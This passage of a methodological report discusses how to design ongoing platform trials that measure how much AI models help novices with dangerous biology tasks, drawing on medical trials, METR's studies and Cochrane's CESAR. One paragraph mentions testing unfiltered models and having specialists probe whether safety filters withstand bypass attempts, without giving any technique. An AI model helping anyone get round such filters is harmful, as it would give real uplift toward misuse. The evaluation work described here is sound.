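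On a platform, the contamination rate can also rise over time, which distorts comparisons between models. Suppose that 20% of controls use AI when the team tests model A, whose true uplift is 20 points. A year later, 40% do so when the team tests model B, whose true uplift is 22 points. If the controls' AI tools help them as much as the tested model would, the team would measure an uplift of 16 points for A and about 13 for B, even though B helps more. Concurrent controls do not prevent this, because the control group for B still uses more AI than the control group for A did.

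### People who will not work without AI

Some controls use AI despite being told not to, and other people may not join the trial at all. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that many people no longer want to join a trial in which they might have to work without AI.

METR's original experiment ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). In August 2025, METR began a second experiment of the same design, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

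This time the results weakly suggested that AI saved time. Among the returning programmers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the new programmers, they took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger.

METR's main reason is that programmers chose whether to take part and which tasks to include. More programmers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One wrote that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. Some programmers were also less likely to finish the tasks METR assigned to the no-AI group, and one finished none of them.

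For example, a programmer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. If AI cuts seven of them to nine hours each and the other three to two hours each, the total falls from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the experiment, AI appears to save only 10%.

The evidence for the direction of the bias in METR's second experiment comes mostly from surveys and conversations, and METR's first experiment showed that programmers judge their own speed with AI poorly. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some people from taking part for reasons unrelated to AI. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. The second experiment is therefore weak evidence about productivity, but much better evidence that an AI-free control group has become hard to maintain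 among people who use AI every day.

Giving participants fixed tasks, one of the redesigns METR is considering, avoids part of this problem because they can't hold back the tasks on which AI would help most. Active Site's trial used fixed tasks, but it assigned people rather than individual tasks to the two conditions. METR warns that this worsens selection in who takes part, since a participant may have to go without AI for the entire study. If experienced AI users are the most likely to refuse, the remaining participants will get less out of a model than a practised attacker would.

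METR also suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people follow the rules. That would suit a written planning task. A trial that teaches laboratory skills over eight weeks cannot easily be shortened, and its control participants have many evenings when they could consult a chatbot.

### When standard care changes during a drug trial

Medical platform trials face a similar choice when a treatment is shown to work and doctors begin giving it to everyone. The simplest solution is to define the control group by current practice instead of a specific treatment. RECOVERY did this, so the care its control group received changed when hospitals adopted dexamethasone, without any decision by the organisers. A control group with the ordinary internet works the same way, because its members can use new AI tools as they spread.

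According to *Efficient adaptive designs for clinical trials of interventions for COVID-19* (2020), when the standard of care changes during a trial, researchers have to choose between estimating the average effect over the whole trial and the effect compared with the most recent standard of care. A developer about to release a model needs the comparison with the most recent standard.

Other platforms replace the control entirely. D'Alessandro and colleagues' main example is the Adaptive COVID-19 Treatment Trial, which compared the antiviral remdesivir with a placebo in its first stage. After remdesivir shortened recovery, everyone in the second stage received it, and the trial tested whether adding another drug, baricitinib, helped further. No patient in the second stage received a placebo alone, so it measured only baricitinib's added benefit, and estimating the total benefit of both drugs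 requires combining the stages.

Greenstreet, Jaki and colleagues (2023) asked in *Design of platform trials with a change in the control treatment arm* what to do with earlier data when a successful treatment becomes the new control while other treatments are still being tested. Suppose drugs A and B start together, and A beats the original control at an interim analysis. From then on, B has to beat A. Patients were randomly assigned to A and B during the same months, so using their earlier results seems fair and efficient.

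Greenstreet and colleagues showed that keeping the data from before drug A became the control often reduces the chance of finding that drug B is better. A became the control because its early results were good, and some of that was probably luck. Suppose that B's true success rate is 30% and A's is 25%, but that in the first stage A happened to reach 30% and B only 24%. In the second stage, B should lead by 5 points on average. If the two stages are the same size and the team combines them, the 6-point deficit from the first stage outweighs that lead, and B appears half a point worse. Discarding the early data halves the sample but removes the effect of A's lucky start.

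For trials in which all treatments start together, Greenstreet and colleagues proved that keeping the early data never raises B's chance of success if only one analysis remains and B must do at least as well as A to pass. The same holds with several analyses left if the trial never drops treatments for poor results, or drops every treatment that falls behind the control. If the rules let a treatment continue while it is slightly behind, the early data can sometimes help. They have no such proof for trials in which treatments join later, but the early data can still do harm there. They also warn that the original thresholds for declaring success no longer guarantee the planned type I error rate after the control changes.

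This reasoning applies only partly to AI. If a public model becomes the new control because people have widely adopted it, its early results in the trial did not cause the change, so the team has no special reason to discard them as lucky. The problem returns if the organisers choose the model that has shown the most uplift so far as the new control.

Once a drug is known to save lives, doctors can't ethically withhold it from a control group. But asking a volunteer to grow cells without a chatbot harms nobody, so an uplift platform trial can keep its original control group for as long as people are willing to join it.

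### Changing the control group of an uplift platform

A platform trial might start with an AI-free control group, but a year later the team might want to compare new models with the best public AI. The team could then restart the comparison, run the old and new control groups side by side for a time, or keep a small AI-free group throughout.

Restarting the control group is the easiest option. The team closes the AI-free group, opens a new one that uses a snapshot of the best public model, and compares every new arm with it. Nobody has to work without AI, so recruitment is easier and contamination matters less. But the trial then measures only the uplift beyond that snapshot, and a long run of small gains would go unnoticed.

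Running both groups side by side measures the difference between them, so later results can be converted to the old scale. With the success rates from the table at the start of this section, the overlap would show that the public model adds 14 points to the AI-free rate. If a later model adds 1 point to the public model's rate, its total uplift is 14 + 1 = 15 points. This total is less certain than either estimate. With 80 people in the AI-free group and 320 in every other group, the standard errors of the two estimates are 3.3 and 3.1 points, and the standard error of their sum is about 4.5. Each further change of control adds another estimate to the sum and more uncertainty.

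The link also goes out of date as users get better at working with the public model. Suppose their growing skill raises its success rate from 19% to 25%, while the newest model's users reach 26% and people without AI still succeed 5% of the time. The newest model's true total uplift is 21 points, but the team would add the old 14-point uplift to the new 1-point difference and get 15. The public model must also be a fixed snapshot, like any overlapping arm. If controls may instead use whatever AI is public that month, the trial stays closer to real life but has no stable condition to link to.

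Keeping an AI-free group throughout avoids these assumptions, and the group can be small. Total uplift is large, so a rough measurement is often enough, but added uplift is small, so measuring it takes most of the participants. With 320 people using the new model and 80 concurrent controls without AI, the 15-point total uplift has a 95% interval of about 8 to 22 points. Enlarging the AI-free group to 320 would narrow the interval only to about 10 to 20 points.

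A control group of 80 is too small for a reliable ratio of success rates, though. At a 5% success rate, it should produce four successes, but two or seven would not be surprising, and the ratio could then be anywhere from about 2 to 8. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the ratio as infinite when nobody in the control group succeeds, and take this as a warning that the model gives people a new ability. In a small group, chance alone can produce that result, so the team should base decisions on the difference in success rates.

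At Active Site's average of 148 hours per participant, 80 AI-free controls every four months would require about 35,500 paid hours a year, compared with about 12,000 for a single overlap of the same size. Contamination and refusals would probably worsen from year to year. But keeping the AI-free group small makes refusals less likely. If the other two groups had 320 people each, a volunteer would have a one-in-nine chance of going without AI, rather than the even chance METR's programmers faced.

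For misuse testing, the small permanent no-AI group seems worthwhile, with the best public AI as the main control. It is the only option that keeps measuring total uplift directly, and a series of reassuring comparisons between successive models would hide that total. The team should write down in advance how much admitted AI use it will tolerate before closing the group. If 20% of the group used AI, a true total uplift of 15 points could measure as low as 12, which is still unmistakably large. If 50% did, it could measure as low as 7.5, with an interval from about −1 to 16 points, so the trial could not rule out zero uplift. If admitted use approached that level, the team could switch to short, closely supervised overlaps, with better pay for the people who have to work without AI.

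## By what rules should models enter and leave the trial?

After deciding what the control group may use, a team must choose which models to test and when to stop testing each one. Two well-known medical platform trials, I-SPY 2 and REMAP-CAP, have formal rules for such choices. Both use incoming results to change the course of the trial, which can shorten it and reduce the number of patients needed, but also makes it more likely that chance findings will mislead the organisers.

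### How I-SPY 2 chose drugs

I-SPY 2 was a phase II trial meant to show which drugs, taken before surgery by patients with early breast cancer, deserved a large phase III trial. Survival takes years to measure, so the team used an earlier outcome, complete response, which meant that no invasive cancer remained in the breast or lymph nodes at surgery. MRI scans in weeks 3 and 12 gave an even earlier indication, which the team used in its running estimates, according to *Multi-platform biomarkers of response to an immune checkpoint inhibitor*.

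Three tumour markers divided the patients into eight subtypes. A drug might help only some subtypes, so the team judged each drug in up to ten groups of subtypes, called signatures. One signature, for example, covered every tumour with high levels of the protein HER2.

Each month, a Bayesian model estimated every drug's complete response rate in every signature, assigning a probability to each possible rate and updating those probabilities as results arrived. The team then calculated each drug's chance of beating standard treatment in a hypothetical phase III trial of 300 patients, half of them taking the drug. *Neoadjuvant T-DM1/pertuzumab and paclitaxel/trastuzumab/pertuzumab for HER2+ breast cancer* explains that a drug "graduated" when that chance reached 85% in at least one signature.

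As a simplified example, suppose that 33% of patients respond to standard treatment and that, given the data so far, the drug is equally likely to add 20 percentage points or 5. A 300-patient trial would detect the larger effect about 95% of the time and the smaller one about 15% of the time. Its predicted chance of success is the average, about 55%, so the drug stays in the platform trial. The drug would graduate only once the larger effect was nearly 90% likely.

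The team dropped a drug for futility if its predicted chance of success fell too low, and closed an arm that reached a fixed maximum size without graduating. Berry, who designed the trial, writes in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (2025) that the team kept each closure confidential until all the arm's patients had had surgery. One patient in five went to the control group, or one in two when only one drug was open for their subtype. The computer assigned the remaining patients more often to drugs that were doing well in their subtype.

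Neratinib, one of the first successes, graduated after 115 patients had received it. In tumours that had high HER2 levels but no hormone receptors, the estimated response rate was 56% with neratinib and 33% in the control group. Across all subtypes, 37% of neratinib patients responded, compared with 20% of controls. Berry attributes only 7 of those 17 percentage points to the drug itself. The other 10 arose because the computer assigned neratinib mainly to patients in whom it worked well. Berry counts them as a benefit to patients, but comparing the raw rates would greatly overestimate the drug's average effect.

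Nine of the 23 drugs had graduated by the time I-SPY 2 ended in 2022, and regulators have since approved four of the nine for some subtypes. The arms could be small because the drugs' effects were large and responses were common. *Neoadjuvant immunotherapy in breast cancer* reports that only 69 patients received the immunotherapy pembrolizumab, which raised the estimated response rate in HER2-negative tumours from 17% to 44%. An ordinary trial needs about 70 people per group to detect a rise like neratinib's, from 33% to 56%, but about 320 per group to detect a doubling of the 6.6% success rate in Active Site's control arm. An uplift platform could therefore use arms as small as I-SPY 2's only to detect large effects on tasks that a fair share of novices can complete.

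### Response-adaptive randomisation in REMAP-CAP

REMAP-CAP tests treatments for people in intensive care with severe pneumonia, including Covid-19. By mid-2025 it had enrolled about 14,000 patients and covered 66 treatments in 18 classes, such as antibiotics and steroids (Mahar, Webb and colleagues, 2025, *Platform trials*). Patients can join comparisons in several classes at once, so these patients had received about 24,500 random assignments.

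The trial reported in *Tocilizumab, sarilumab and anakinra in critically ill patients with COVID-19* has no maximum sample size. The team analyses results at regular intervals and keeps randomising patients within a class of treatment until the results meet criteria fixed in advance.

The team also uses these analyses to change each new patient's chance of getting each treatment, which statisticians call response-adaptive randomisation. According to *Trial Refresh*, the chance in such trials is proportional to the probability that the treatment is best for that kind of patient. If one treatment has a 60% probability of being best and another has 20%, a new patient is three times as likely to get the first.

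However, early results are noisy, and the rule can favor a treatment that looks better only by chance. Suppose ten patients have received each of two treatments, and four have recovered on the first but only one on the second. A simple Bayesian calculation with no prior preference gives the first treatment a 93% probability of being better, so it would get 93% of the next patients. But if both treatments cure a quarter of patients, a gap of three or more recoveries would still appear about one time in five. The mistake would then take a long time to discover, because few new patients would get the second treatment.

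An early adaptive trial in the 1980s tested ECMO, a form of artificial lung support, on critically ill newborns. Its rule shifted assignment towards whichever treatment was succeeding. One baby received conventional treatment and died, and 11 received ECMO and survived. The imbalance was so controversial that it helped motivate a second trial with fixed randomisation. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, say that adaptive assignment was little used for the next 20 years, largely because of this dispute.

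Proschan and Evans (2020) argue in *Resist the Temptation of Response-Adaptive Randomization* that response-adaptive randomization causes bias when conditions change and makes estimates less efficient. In other critics' simulated trials of at most 200 patients, the worse treatment had up to a 43% chance of getting over 20 more patients than the better one. Villar, Robertson and Rosenberger (2021) replied in *The Temptation of Overgeneralizing Response-adaptive Randomization* that these problems are not new and do not apply to every form of the method.

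Robertson and colleagues' simulations support that reply. They compared several rules in a trial of 200 patients in which one treatment cured 25% and the other 35%. Thompson sampling, a rule like the one in the ten-patient example, assigns patients according to the probability that each treatment is better. A biased-coin rule shifts assignment toward a moderate imbalance calculated from the estimated cure rates.

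| Assignment rule | Average number cured | Chance that the worse treatment gets over 20 more patients |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 60 | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | 14% |
| Biased coin | 61 | 0.3% |

The rule that cured the most patients also had the greatest risk of misdirecting them. The risk for Thompson sampling fell to 4% with 654 patients.

Changes over time make matters worse, because a treatment given to most of the later patients will seem to have caused any general improvement. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations in which success rates rose by 24 points over a trial of 100 patients. The false positive rate rose from 5% to almost 25% under one strongly adaptive rule, but stayed close to 5% under a rule with milder imbalances. REMAP-CAP's analysis adjusts for time in two-week blocks, but this protection depends on assumptions like those of the regressions in the section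 on time trends.

The two camps on response-adaptive randomization are closer than their papers suggest. *A Discussion with Michael Proschan on Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) describes a conversation between Proschan and Scott Berry of Berry Consultants, which designs such trials. According to the firm's summary, the method is efficient mainly in trials with many arms and can lose power when there are only two. With 200 people in two groups, a split of 150 to 50 gives an estimate with a third more variance than an equal split, if results vary equally in both groups. AI models arrive one at a time, so an uplift platform would often have only one model and a control group open, which is the case where the method helps least.

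### Who benefits when the better arm gets more people?

The main argument for response-adaptive randomisation is ethical. Berry illustrates it with two treatments whose success rates are completely unknown. If doctors ignore the results as they come in, they can expect to cure 50 of 100 patients, compared with about 65 under the best possible adaptive strategy. He argues that treating patients well inside a trial matters as much as treating later patients well.

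Participants in an uplift trial aren't ill, and those who fail at the task lose little beyond perhaps a bonus, which the team could pay to everyone. Some may dislike working without AI, and the team can respect that preference by telling them honestly, before they join, how likely they are to be assigned to the group without it.

Berry and his critics agree that the right balance depends on how many of the people who stand to benefit are in the trial. Berry contrasts Tay–Sachs disease, which affects fewer than 50 newborns a year in the United States, with coronary artery disease, which kills about 380,000 people there each year. A Tay–Sachs trial may include most of the patients it could ever help, while a coronary artery disease trial leaves out nearly all of them. An uplift trial protects the possible victims of misuse, who are all outside it. The team therefore owes its participants safe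 conditions and no wasted time, but it has no duty to give more of them the stronger model.

Favouring one arm can still make statistical sense. Berry helped design a trial of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab that compared five doses with a placebo and allowed for 14 interim analyses. The trial was mainly meant to learn about whichever dose would go into phase III. The two highest doses did well early on and received 48% of the patients, while the two lowest received 12%. An uplift team could use a similar design to find out which configuration of one model, such as its tools and instructions, helps novices most, because all the configurations would be available at once and could be compared in the same weeks. For successive models, fixed assignment is simpler and safer, and *Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?* notes that RECOVERY also used fixed probabilities.

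### Which models should get an arm?

Testing all 44 models in Amar Ujala's count for 2026, at about 600 people each, would take more than 26,000 participants. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States and concluded, in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, that such studies are not viable for every new release. A platform that admitted one model a quarter would need about 2,400 people a year.

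Benchmark scores are the obvious way to choose which models enter the trial. The master protocol could require a new model to beat the last tested one by more than the margin of error on benchmarks close to the trial's tasks, such as finding faults in laboratory procedures. The Active Site trial showed that high scores do not guarantee uplift, but this rule depends only on the weaker assumption that a model that scores no higher than one already tested is unlikely to help novices much more.

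That assumption can fail, because a change in how people use a model may matter more than its score. In early work on their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button, and people found the video and voice distracting. The text-based model o1 seemed to resolve the equipment problem. The screen should therefore also admit a model that offers a new kind of help, even without a higher score. The team could occasionally admit a randomly chosen model that failed the screen, to see how much the screen misses. Someone other than the developers should apply these rules, because a company that chose its own entries could hold back the model it was most worried about.

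Once admitted, the model needs a fixed snapshot, and the developer must agree to keep that snapshot available until the arm closes. The arm's appendix should also record the prompts and the interface, which studies often leave out, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

The team must also decide whether to switch off the safety filters. Testing each model both ways would double the number of model arms, but the team can usually avoid this by testing the unfiltered version first. If that version adds less uplift than the team considers dangerous, the filtered version should be no worse, since filters only withhold help. If it adds more, the team must then find out whether the filters withstand attempts to bypass them. Specialists can test that far more cheaply than a group of novices in a laboratory.

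Participants' training also has to be equal across arms. A platform could train everyone before random assignment, as Active Site did, and then give every arm a short session of the same length. Controls would practise searching the web, and the other participants would practise using their assigned model. Over several years, staff may learn to write better instructions for each new model, and newer models would then look more helpful partly because their users were better taught. Fixing the length and content of the training in the master protocol would limit this, although a model with new features may need some new material.

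### When should an arm close?

A team could close an uplift arm because it has enough evidence that the model gives dangerous uplift or that uplift is below a stated limit, or because a newer model has made the result less useful. The first two reasons depend on the trial's results, so they need statistical rules.

Checking results repeatedly makes false positives more likely. If a team tests a useless model five times as the data build up, at the 5% level each time, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. One common solution is to set a much stricter standard for early checks. With four interim analyses at the 0.1% level and a final one at 5%, the total risk is at most 5.4%. A very helpful model could still finish early. One that raised success from 7% to 30% would more often than not meet the strict standard with 80 of the planned 320 people in each group.

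An arm that closes early because of strong results tends to overstate uplift, since chance can help it reach the stopping threshold. In misuse testing, this is a cautious error. An arm that closes early because uplift looks low tends to understate it, which is more dangerous. The team should therefore make it harder to close an arm for low uplift than for high uplift, or allow closure for low uplift only once the arm reaches its full planned sample size.

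I-SPY 2's graduation rule would need a similar change. Its 85% threshold kept weak drugs out of expensive phase III trials. An uplift platform could also use small first-stage arms to decide which models get a full test, but its worst mistake would be to drop a dangerous model. It should therefore fully test any model with, say, a 20% predicted chance of showing dangerous uplift.

Both kinds of rule depend on results that arrive during recruitment. If an arm recruits for eight weeks and the laboratory work takes each participant eight weeks, as at Active Site, the first complete results arrive just as recruitment ends. I-SPY 2 solved this by using tumour shrinkage on MRI scans as an early measure. It linked shrinkage to the final outcome using data from an earlier trial, I-SPY 1, and updated the link with data from its own patients. An uplift team could use progress on early laboratory steps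 in the same way, starting from Active Site's records.

Early steps may predict little, however. In the Los Alamos pilot, nine of the ten participants passed the first day's work. The second day was harder, and one of the four remaining controls and three of the five ChatGPT users succeeded. An early outcome has to predict final success among people with the model as well as those without it. A chatbot that explains the easy steps well but gives false details about the hard ones would look more helpful at week two than at week eight.

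A model is superseded when a better one passes the entry screen, but people may keep using the old one. If the developer has withdrawn it and nobody else can run it, closing the arm loses little. If its weights are public, people can use it indefinitely, so the arm should run to full size unless a clearly stronger model has already shown low uplift. The team should publish the results of every arm it closes, even if the interval is wide, because otherwise readers will see only the models that produced striking results.

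### How a test against a margin works

A trial that finds no significant difference does not show that a model is safe, because the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. Like the equivalence tests described earlier, a test for low uplift uses a margin, which here is the largest uplift the team would accept. The model passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for its uplift falls below the margin.

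Suppose the margin is 8 percentage points, and 7.5% of controls and 10% of the model's users complete the task, for an estimated uplift of 2.5 points. With 40 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from about −10 to +15 points. The difference is not significant, but the model fails the test because its true uplift could easily be more than 8 points. With 320 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval runs from about −2 to +7, and the model passes.

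By this standard, Active Site's result, with an interval of about −10 to +7 points, would have passed at a margin of 8 points but not at 5, so the team must fix the margin before it sees the data. The margin should come from the decision the trial informs, such as the uplift at which the developer would add safeguards, and not from the number of people the team can recruit. It should apply to total uplift, because small gains between successive models can add up to a large total.

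A margin of 8 points may still allow a large effect, because on a base of 7.5% an uplift of that size more than doubles a novice's chance of success. A margin of 3 points would be more reassuring but would need many more participants. If the model truly adds nothing and 6.6% of both groups succeed, a trial with 80% power needs about 150 people per group for an 8-point margin and about 1,080 for a 3-point margin. If the true uplift is 3 points, the 8-point margin needs about 470 people per group.

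When successes are rare, a platform may be able to rule out large uplift but not moderate uplift. Using a task that more novices can finish does not solve this problem, because results vary more when success rates are closer to one half. A score that adds up progress over many steps may help, if the team can justify a margin on that scale.

### One error rate per model, or one for the whole trial?

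A platform trial without an end date will eventually produce a false positive. If it tests 20 models that give no uplift, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%, or somewhat less if the models share a control group. Statisticians call this chance the familywise error rate. The team can control the false positive rate for each model separately, or try to limit the familywise rate across the whole trial.

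The argument for controlling the false positive rate separately for each model is that each model's uplift is a separate question. A developer deciding about its own model has no reason to demand stronger evidence just because the same laboratory tested 19 others. If different teams had run the 20 trials, few people would suggest a joint correction. I-SPY 2 also defined errors separately for each arm. Berry counted a drug's graduation as a false positive only if no patients in the signature it graduated in would benefit from it.

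The case for controlling false positives across all models is strongest when people read the results together. If someone looks at 20 arms and reports only the most alarming result, that result will often be due to chance. A government that wants to know whether any current model gives dangerous uplift is asking one question about all the arms, so the answer should account for how many there were.

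The team could cap the total risk of a false positive over an endless trial at 5% by allowing a 2.5% risk for the first model, 1.25% for the second, and so on, halving it each time. The tenth model would then face a threshold of about 0.005% and need roughly three times as many people as at 5%. Without those extra people, the trial would be more likely to miss real uplift from later models, which are probably the more capable ones. The constant 0.5% threshold in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would hold the total risk over 20 models that give no uplift to about 10%. But any stricter threshold makes the trial more likely to miss a dangerous model unless the team recruits more people.

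For misuse testing, separate control seems right for the main test of each model, except when a developer enters several versions of a model and intends to release whichever one passes the test against the margin. If five versions each have a true uplift exactly at the margin, each has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one passes is up to 12%. The team should correct for the number of versions that contribute to one release decision.

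Whichever rule it chooses, the team has to check how the whole design behaves, because stopping rules and shared controls interact. The usual method, according to Mahar and colleagues, is to simulate thousands of trials under many conditions. This can take many months before the trial opens, and the team has to repeat it when the protocol changes. The team should also report its statistical methods clearly. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review of 65 trials with response-adaptive randomisation, in which 71% lacked clear details of how the statistics worked.

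### Should uplift studies test hypotheses at all?

Romero-Severson and colleagues reject much of this approach. They argue that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and the outcome is too hard to measure. They would prefer a detailed record of what participants do with the model, where they go wrong and why.

Their own pilot shows the problem with small trials. Ten laboratory employees with no experience of practical biology tried to put a gene into bacteria and make them produce a protein. Five had only the internet (the controls), and five also had ChatGPT o1. On the first attempt, one control and three ChatGPT users finished all three days of work. After a second attempt, three controls and four ChatGPT users had finished, and tests confirmed the protein for two controls and three ChatGPT users. If the model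 made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot provides little evidence of how often novices would finish alone.

However, tests are still worth running when people differ from one another, though they need more participants. Random assignment spreads those differences across the groups, and the confidence interval reflects any imbalance left by chance. Active Site's blind judging of samples also showed that a team can measure the outcome objectively.

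Romero-Severson and colleagues also say that nobody currently uses uplift studies for a simple yes-or-no decision. That is a weak basis for designing a misuse trial, because developers do use uplift evidence to decide on safeguards. A developer cannot use a detailed account of how ten people worked to determine whether uplift is above or below its limit.

Their rule of thumb for sample size has a similar weakness. They suggest dividing one by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. An attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure would try about 100 times, so by this rule the study should have at least 100 people using the model. But if each person has a 1% chance of success, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 will succeed. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success requires about 300 people, and one success would not show that the model caused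 it.

Their case for description is much stronger as an addition to testing. A success rate would not have revealed the imaginary red buttons, which point to a specific weakness that a later model may not have. They also recommend dividing the work into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one. In their pilot, only four of the ten people reached the third day on the first attempt, so six gave no information about that day. Segments would give a platform more information from each participant and could show which steps a new model had made easier.

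A platform could therefore name one main outcome and one margin for each model in advance, and report everything else descriptively, with intervals but no pass/fail conclusions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also favours estimates with intervals over a simple split between significant and not significant. Keeping the descriptive results out of the release decision matters because testing all 22 of Active Site's smaller steps at the 5% level would produce, on average, about one false positive for each model that provides no uplift.

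## Which studies of AI tools already work partly like a platform trial?

CESAR, run by the research network Cochrane, tests AI tools for medical reviews and already has entry and stopping rules like those an uplift platform would need. It has a master protocol, a human-only control and numerical limits for dropping a tool. In misuse testing, Anthropic has run biology uplift trials on several generations of its Claude models, but as separate trials whose conditions changed from one to the next.

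### How CESAR tests tools for medical reviews

A systematic review answers a medical question by finding every relevant study, checking its quality and combining the results. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) reports that a review can take more than a year, partly because reviewers screen tens of thousands of search results by hand to find a handful of studies. About 15% of the data items reviewers copy from those studies contain errors, most of them minor.

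AI tools could do some of this work, and many reviewers have tried them. In a 2022 survey of 253 people who produce reviews and guidelines, 89% had used an automation tool. Many later stopped using these tools, and the most common barrier was not knowing how well a given tool performed. Developers update the tools often, so the results of a single evaluation may be out of date before anyone uses them, and a single uplift study has the same weakness. In *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, Gerald Gartlehner of Cochrane Austria, who leads CESAR, gives this as a reason for borrowing the platform design.

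*Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for CESAR, published in August 2026. It covers three tasks: discarding irrelevant studies by their titles and abstracts, reading the full text of those that remain, and extracting data from the studies that qualify. In the control condition, two trained researchers do each step independently, without AI. The AI tools either assist a researcher or do the task alone.

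*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, Gartlehner's slides for the US National Academies, describes a study that tests AI tools during 10 to 15 real updates of Cochrane reviews. The team chooses the updates for convenience and allocates the tools by block randomisation. Gartlehner expects the study to take six to eight months, with an exploratory and descriptive statistical analysis.

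The team measures accuracy, the time each task takes and how easy the tool is to use. It also sorts errors by how much harm they could do, from harmless differences to mistakes that could lead a review to a wrong conclusion, and traces their effect on the review's findings. Gartlehner says nobody has yet quantified that effect. The team runs each fully automated task ten times within a single day to see whether the tool gives the same answers. These runs measure random variation in the tool's output, but they are too close together to detect a developer changing the underlying model a month later, which is the kind of change that worried the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed.

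### How tools enter and leave CESAR

Cochrane invited proposals in late 2025 and received 48 for two places. It reports that its staff first narrowed the field to 18 tools for screening or data extraction that were already available, had some prior evaluation and would be affordable to use widely. They then scored the 18, giving double weight to evidence of validation and to agreement with the RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis) guidelines. Seven volunteer advisers considered the nine highest-scoring tools, removed two for lack of public evaluation studies and ranked the rest. Cochrane preferred tools that handled both screening and data extraction, but one that could not extract data still reached the final seven.

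The top two were Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. Five more tools are on a reserve list, which the team can use if the first two fall short. The choice depended on judgement as well as scores. Gartlehner reports that Laser AI scored 6 out of 10 for agreement with RAISE, lower than four tools that the advisers ranked below it or dropped. He also discloses that RTI International, a research institute where he works, invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024, and that he has no personal stake in either tool. Fixing the entry and removal rules in advance makes such a connection less worrying, because the team has less discretion once it sees the results.

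Whether a tool is removed depends on two limits for each measure. The lower limits come from earlier research and a survey of what people in the field expect of AI tools. In the table, sensitivity is the share of relevant studies or data that a tool finds, and specificity is the share of irrelevant studies that it rejects.

| Measure | Drop the tool if its result is | Also drop it if the upper end of the 95% interval is |
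|---|---|---|
| Screening: sensitivity | below 80% | below 95% |
| Full-text screening: specificity | below 50% | below 60% |
| Data extraction: sensitivity | below 90% | below 98% |
| Data extraction: major errors | above 3% | above 2.5% |

There are similar limits, 57 and 75, for the tool's score on a standard usability questionnaire.

The right-hand column favors a new tool, at least in the first three rows. Suppose a tool finds 18 of the 20 relevant studies in the first few reviews. Its sensitivity is 90%, with an interval from about 70% to 97%, and it stays because that interval includes the 95% that demanding users expect. If it finds 180 of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%, which excludes 95%, and the tool is dropped. Surviving an early analysis therefore means only that the data cannot yet rule out that a tool meets the 95% standard.

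For major errors, the upper end of the interval is the pessimistic estimate, so the same rule becomes very strict. It would remove a tool that made no major errors in 100 data items, because the interval would still reach about 3.6%. Either the slide contains a mistake, or a tool has to extract about 150 items without a major error to stay in the study.

CESAR has not yet shown whether these rules work in practice. Cochrane began with two teams of review authors, trained them on both tools before a pilot, and aimed for interim analyses in mid-2026. On 16 September 2026, it still expected the findings later that year. CESAR is planned to last six to eight months, whereas a platform trial has no fixed end. If it finishes on schedule, it may never need to replace a tool, which is the step that most distinguishes a platform trial from an ordinary trial with several arms.

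### Why misuse testing is harder

In CESAR, dropping a weak tool is the cautious decision, because the worst outcome would be to recommend a tool that misses important studies. A misuse platform would have to reverse CESAR's rules and I-SPY 2's. If it copied the 80% rule, for example, it would close arms on a low point estimate even when the data could not rule out a dangerous amount of uplift.

The measurements are also much easier to collect. One review involves thousands of screening decisions, while a participant in the Active Site trial produced one main result after eight weeks. But those thousands of decisions provide less evidence than they appear to, because sensitivity depends only on the relevant studies, and there may be 20 of those among 20,000 search results. Studies on the same medical question also tend to be similarly easy or hard to recognise, so a confidence interval that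 treats them as independent will be too narrow.

A new tool can work through the same search results as an old one, and the team can check both against the human reviewers' recorded decisions. Those decisions do not become outdated when people get better at using AI, which is a large advantage over a control group of novices. However, the time the reviewers took could become outdated, and the check would fail if a developer had trained its tool on the finished review. CESAR partly avoids the training problem by testing tools on reviews still in progress.

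Another difference is that CESAR studies the people its results concern, review authors who might use the tools afterwards, whereas misuse researchers have to recruit volunteers to stand in for attackers. Cochrane also rejected tools whose evaluations were available only under a confidentiality agreement, but some misuse studies have to stay secret.

Cochrane signed legally binding contracts with both developers, covering matters such as data protection, and paid them a small amount for taking part. A similar contract would suit misuse testing, where an uplift platform could use it to hold developers to their promises about model snapshots.

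### Anthropic's biology trials

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, with each major release. Two of these cards describe trials in which people did a written biology task with or without Claude. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 appeared in May 2025, and the *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 appeared in November 2025. Anthropic has released stronger models since.

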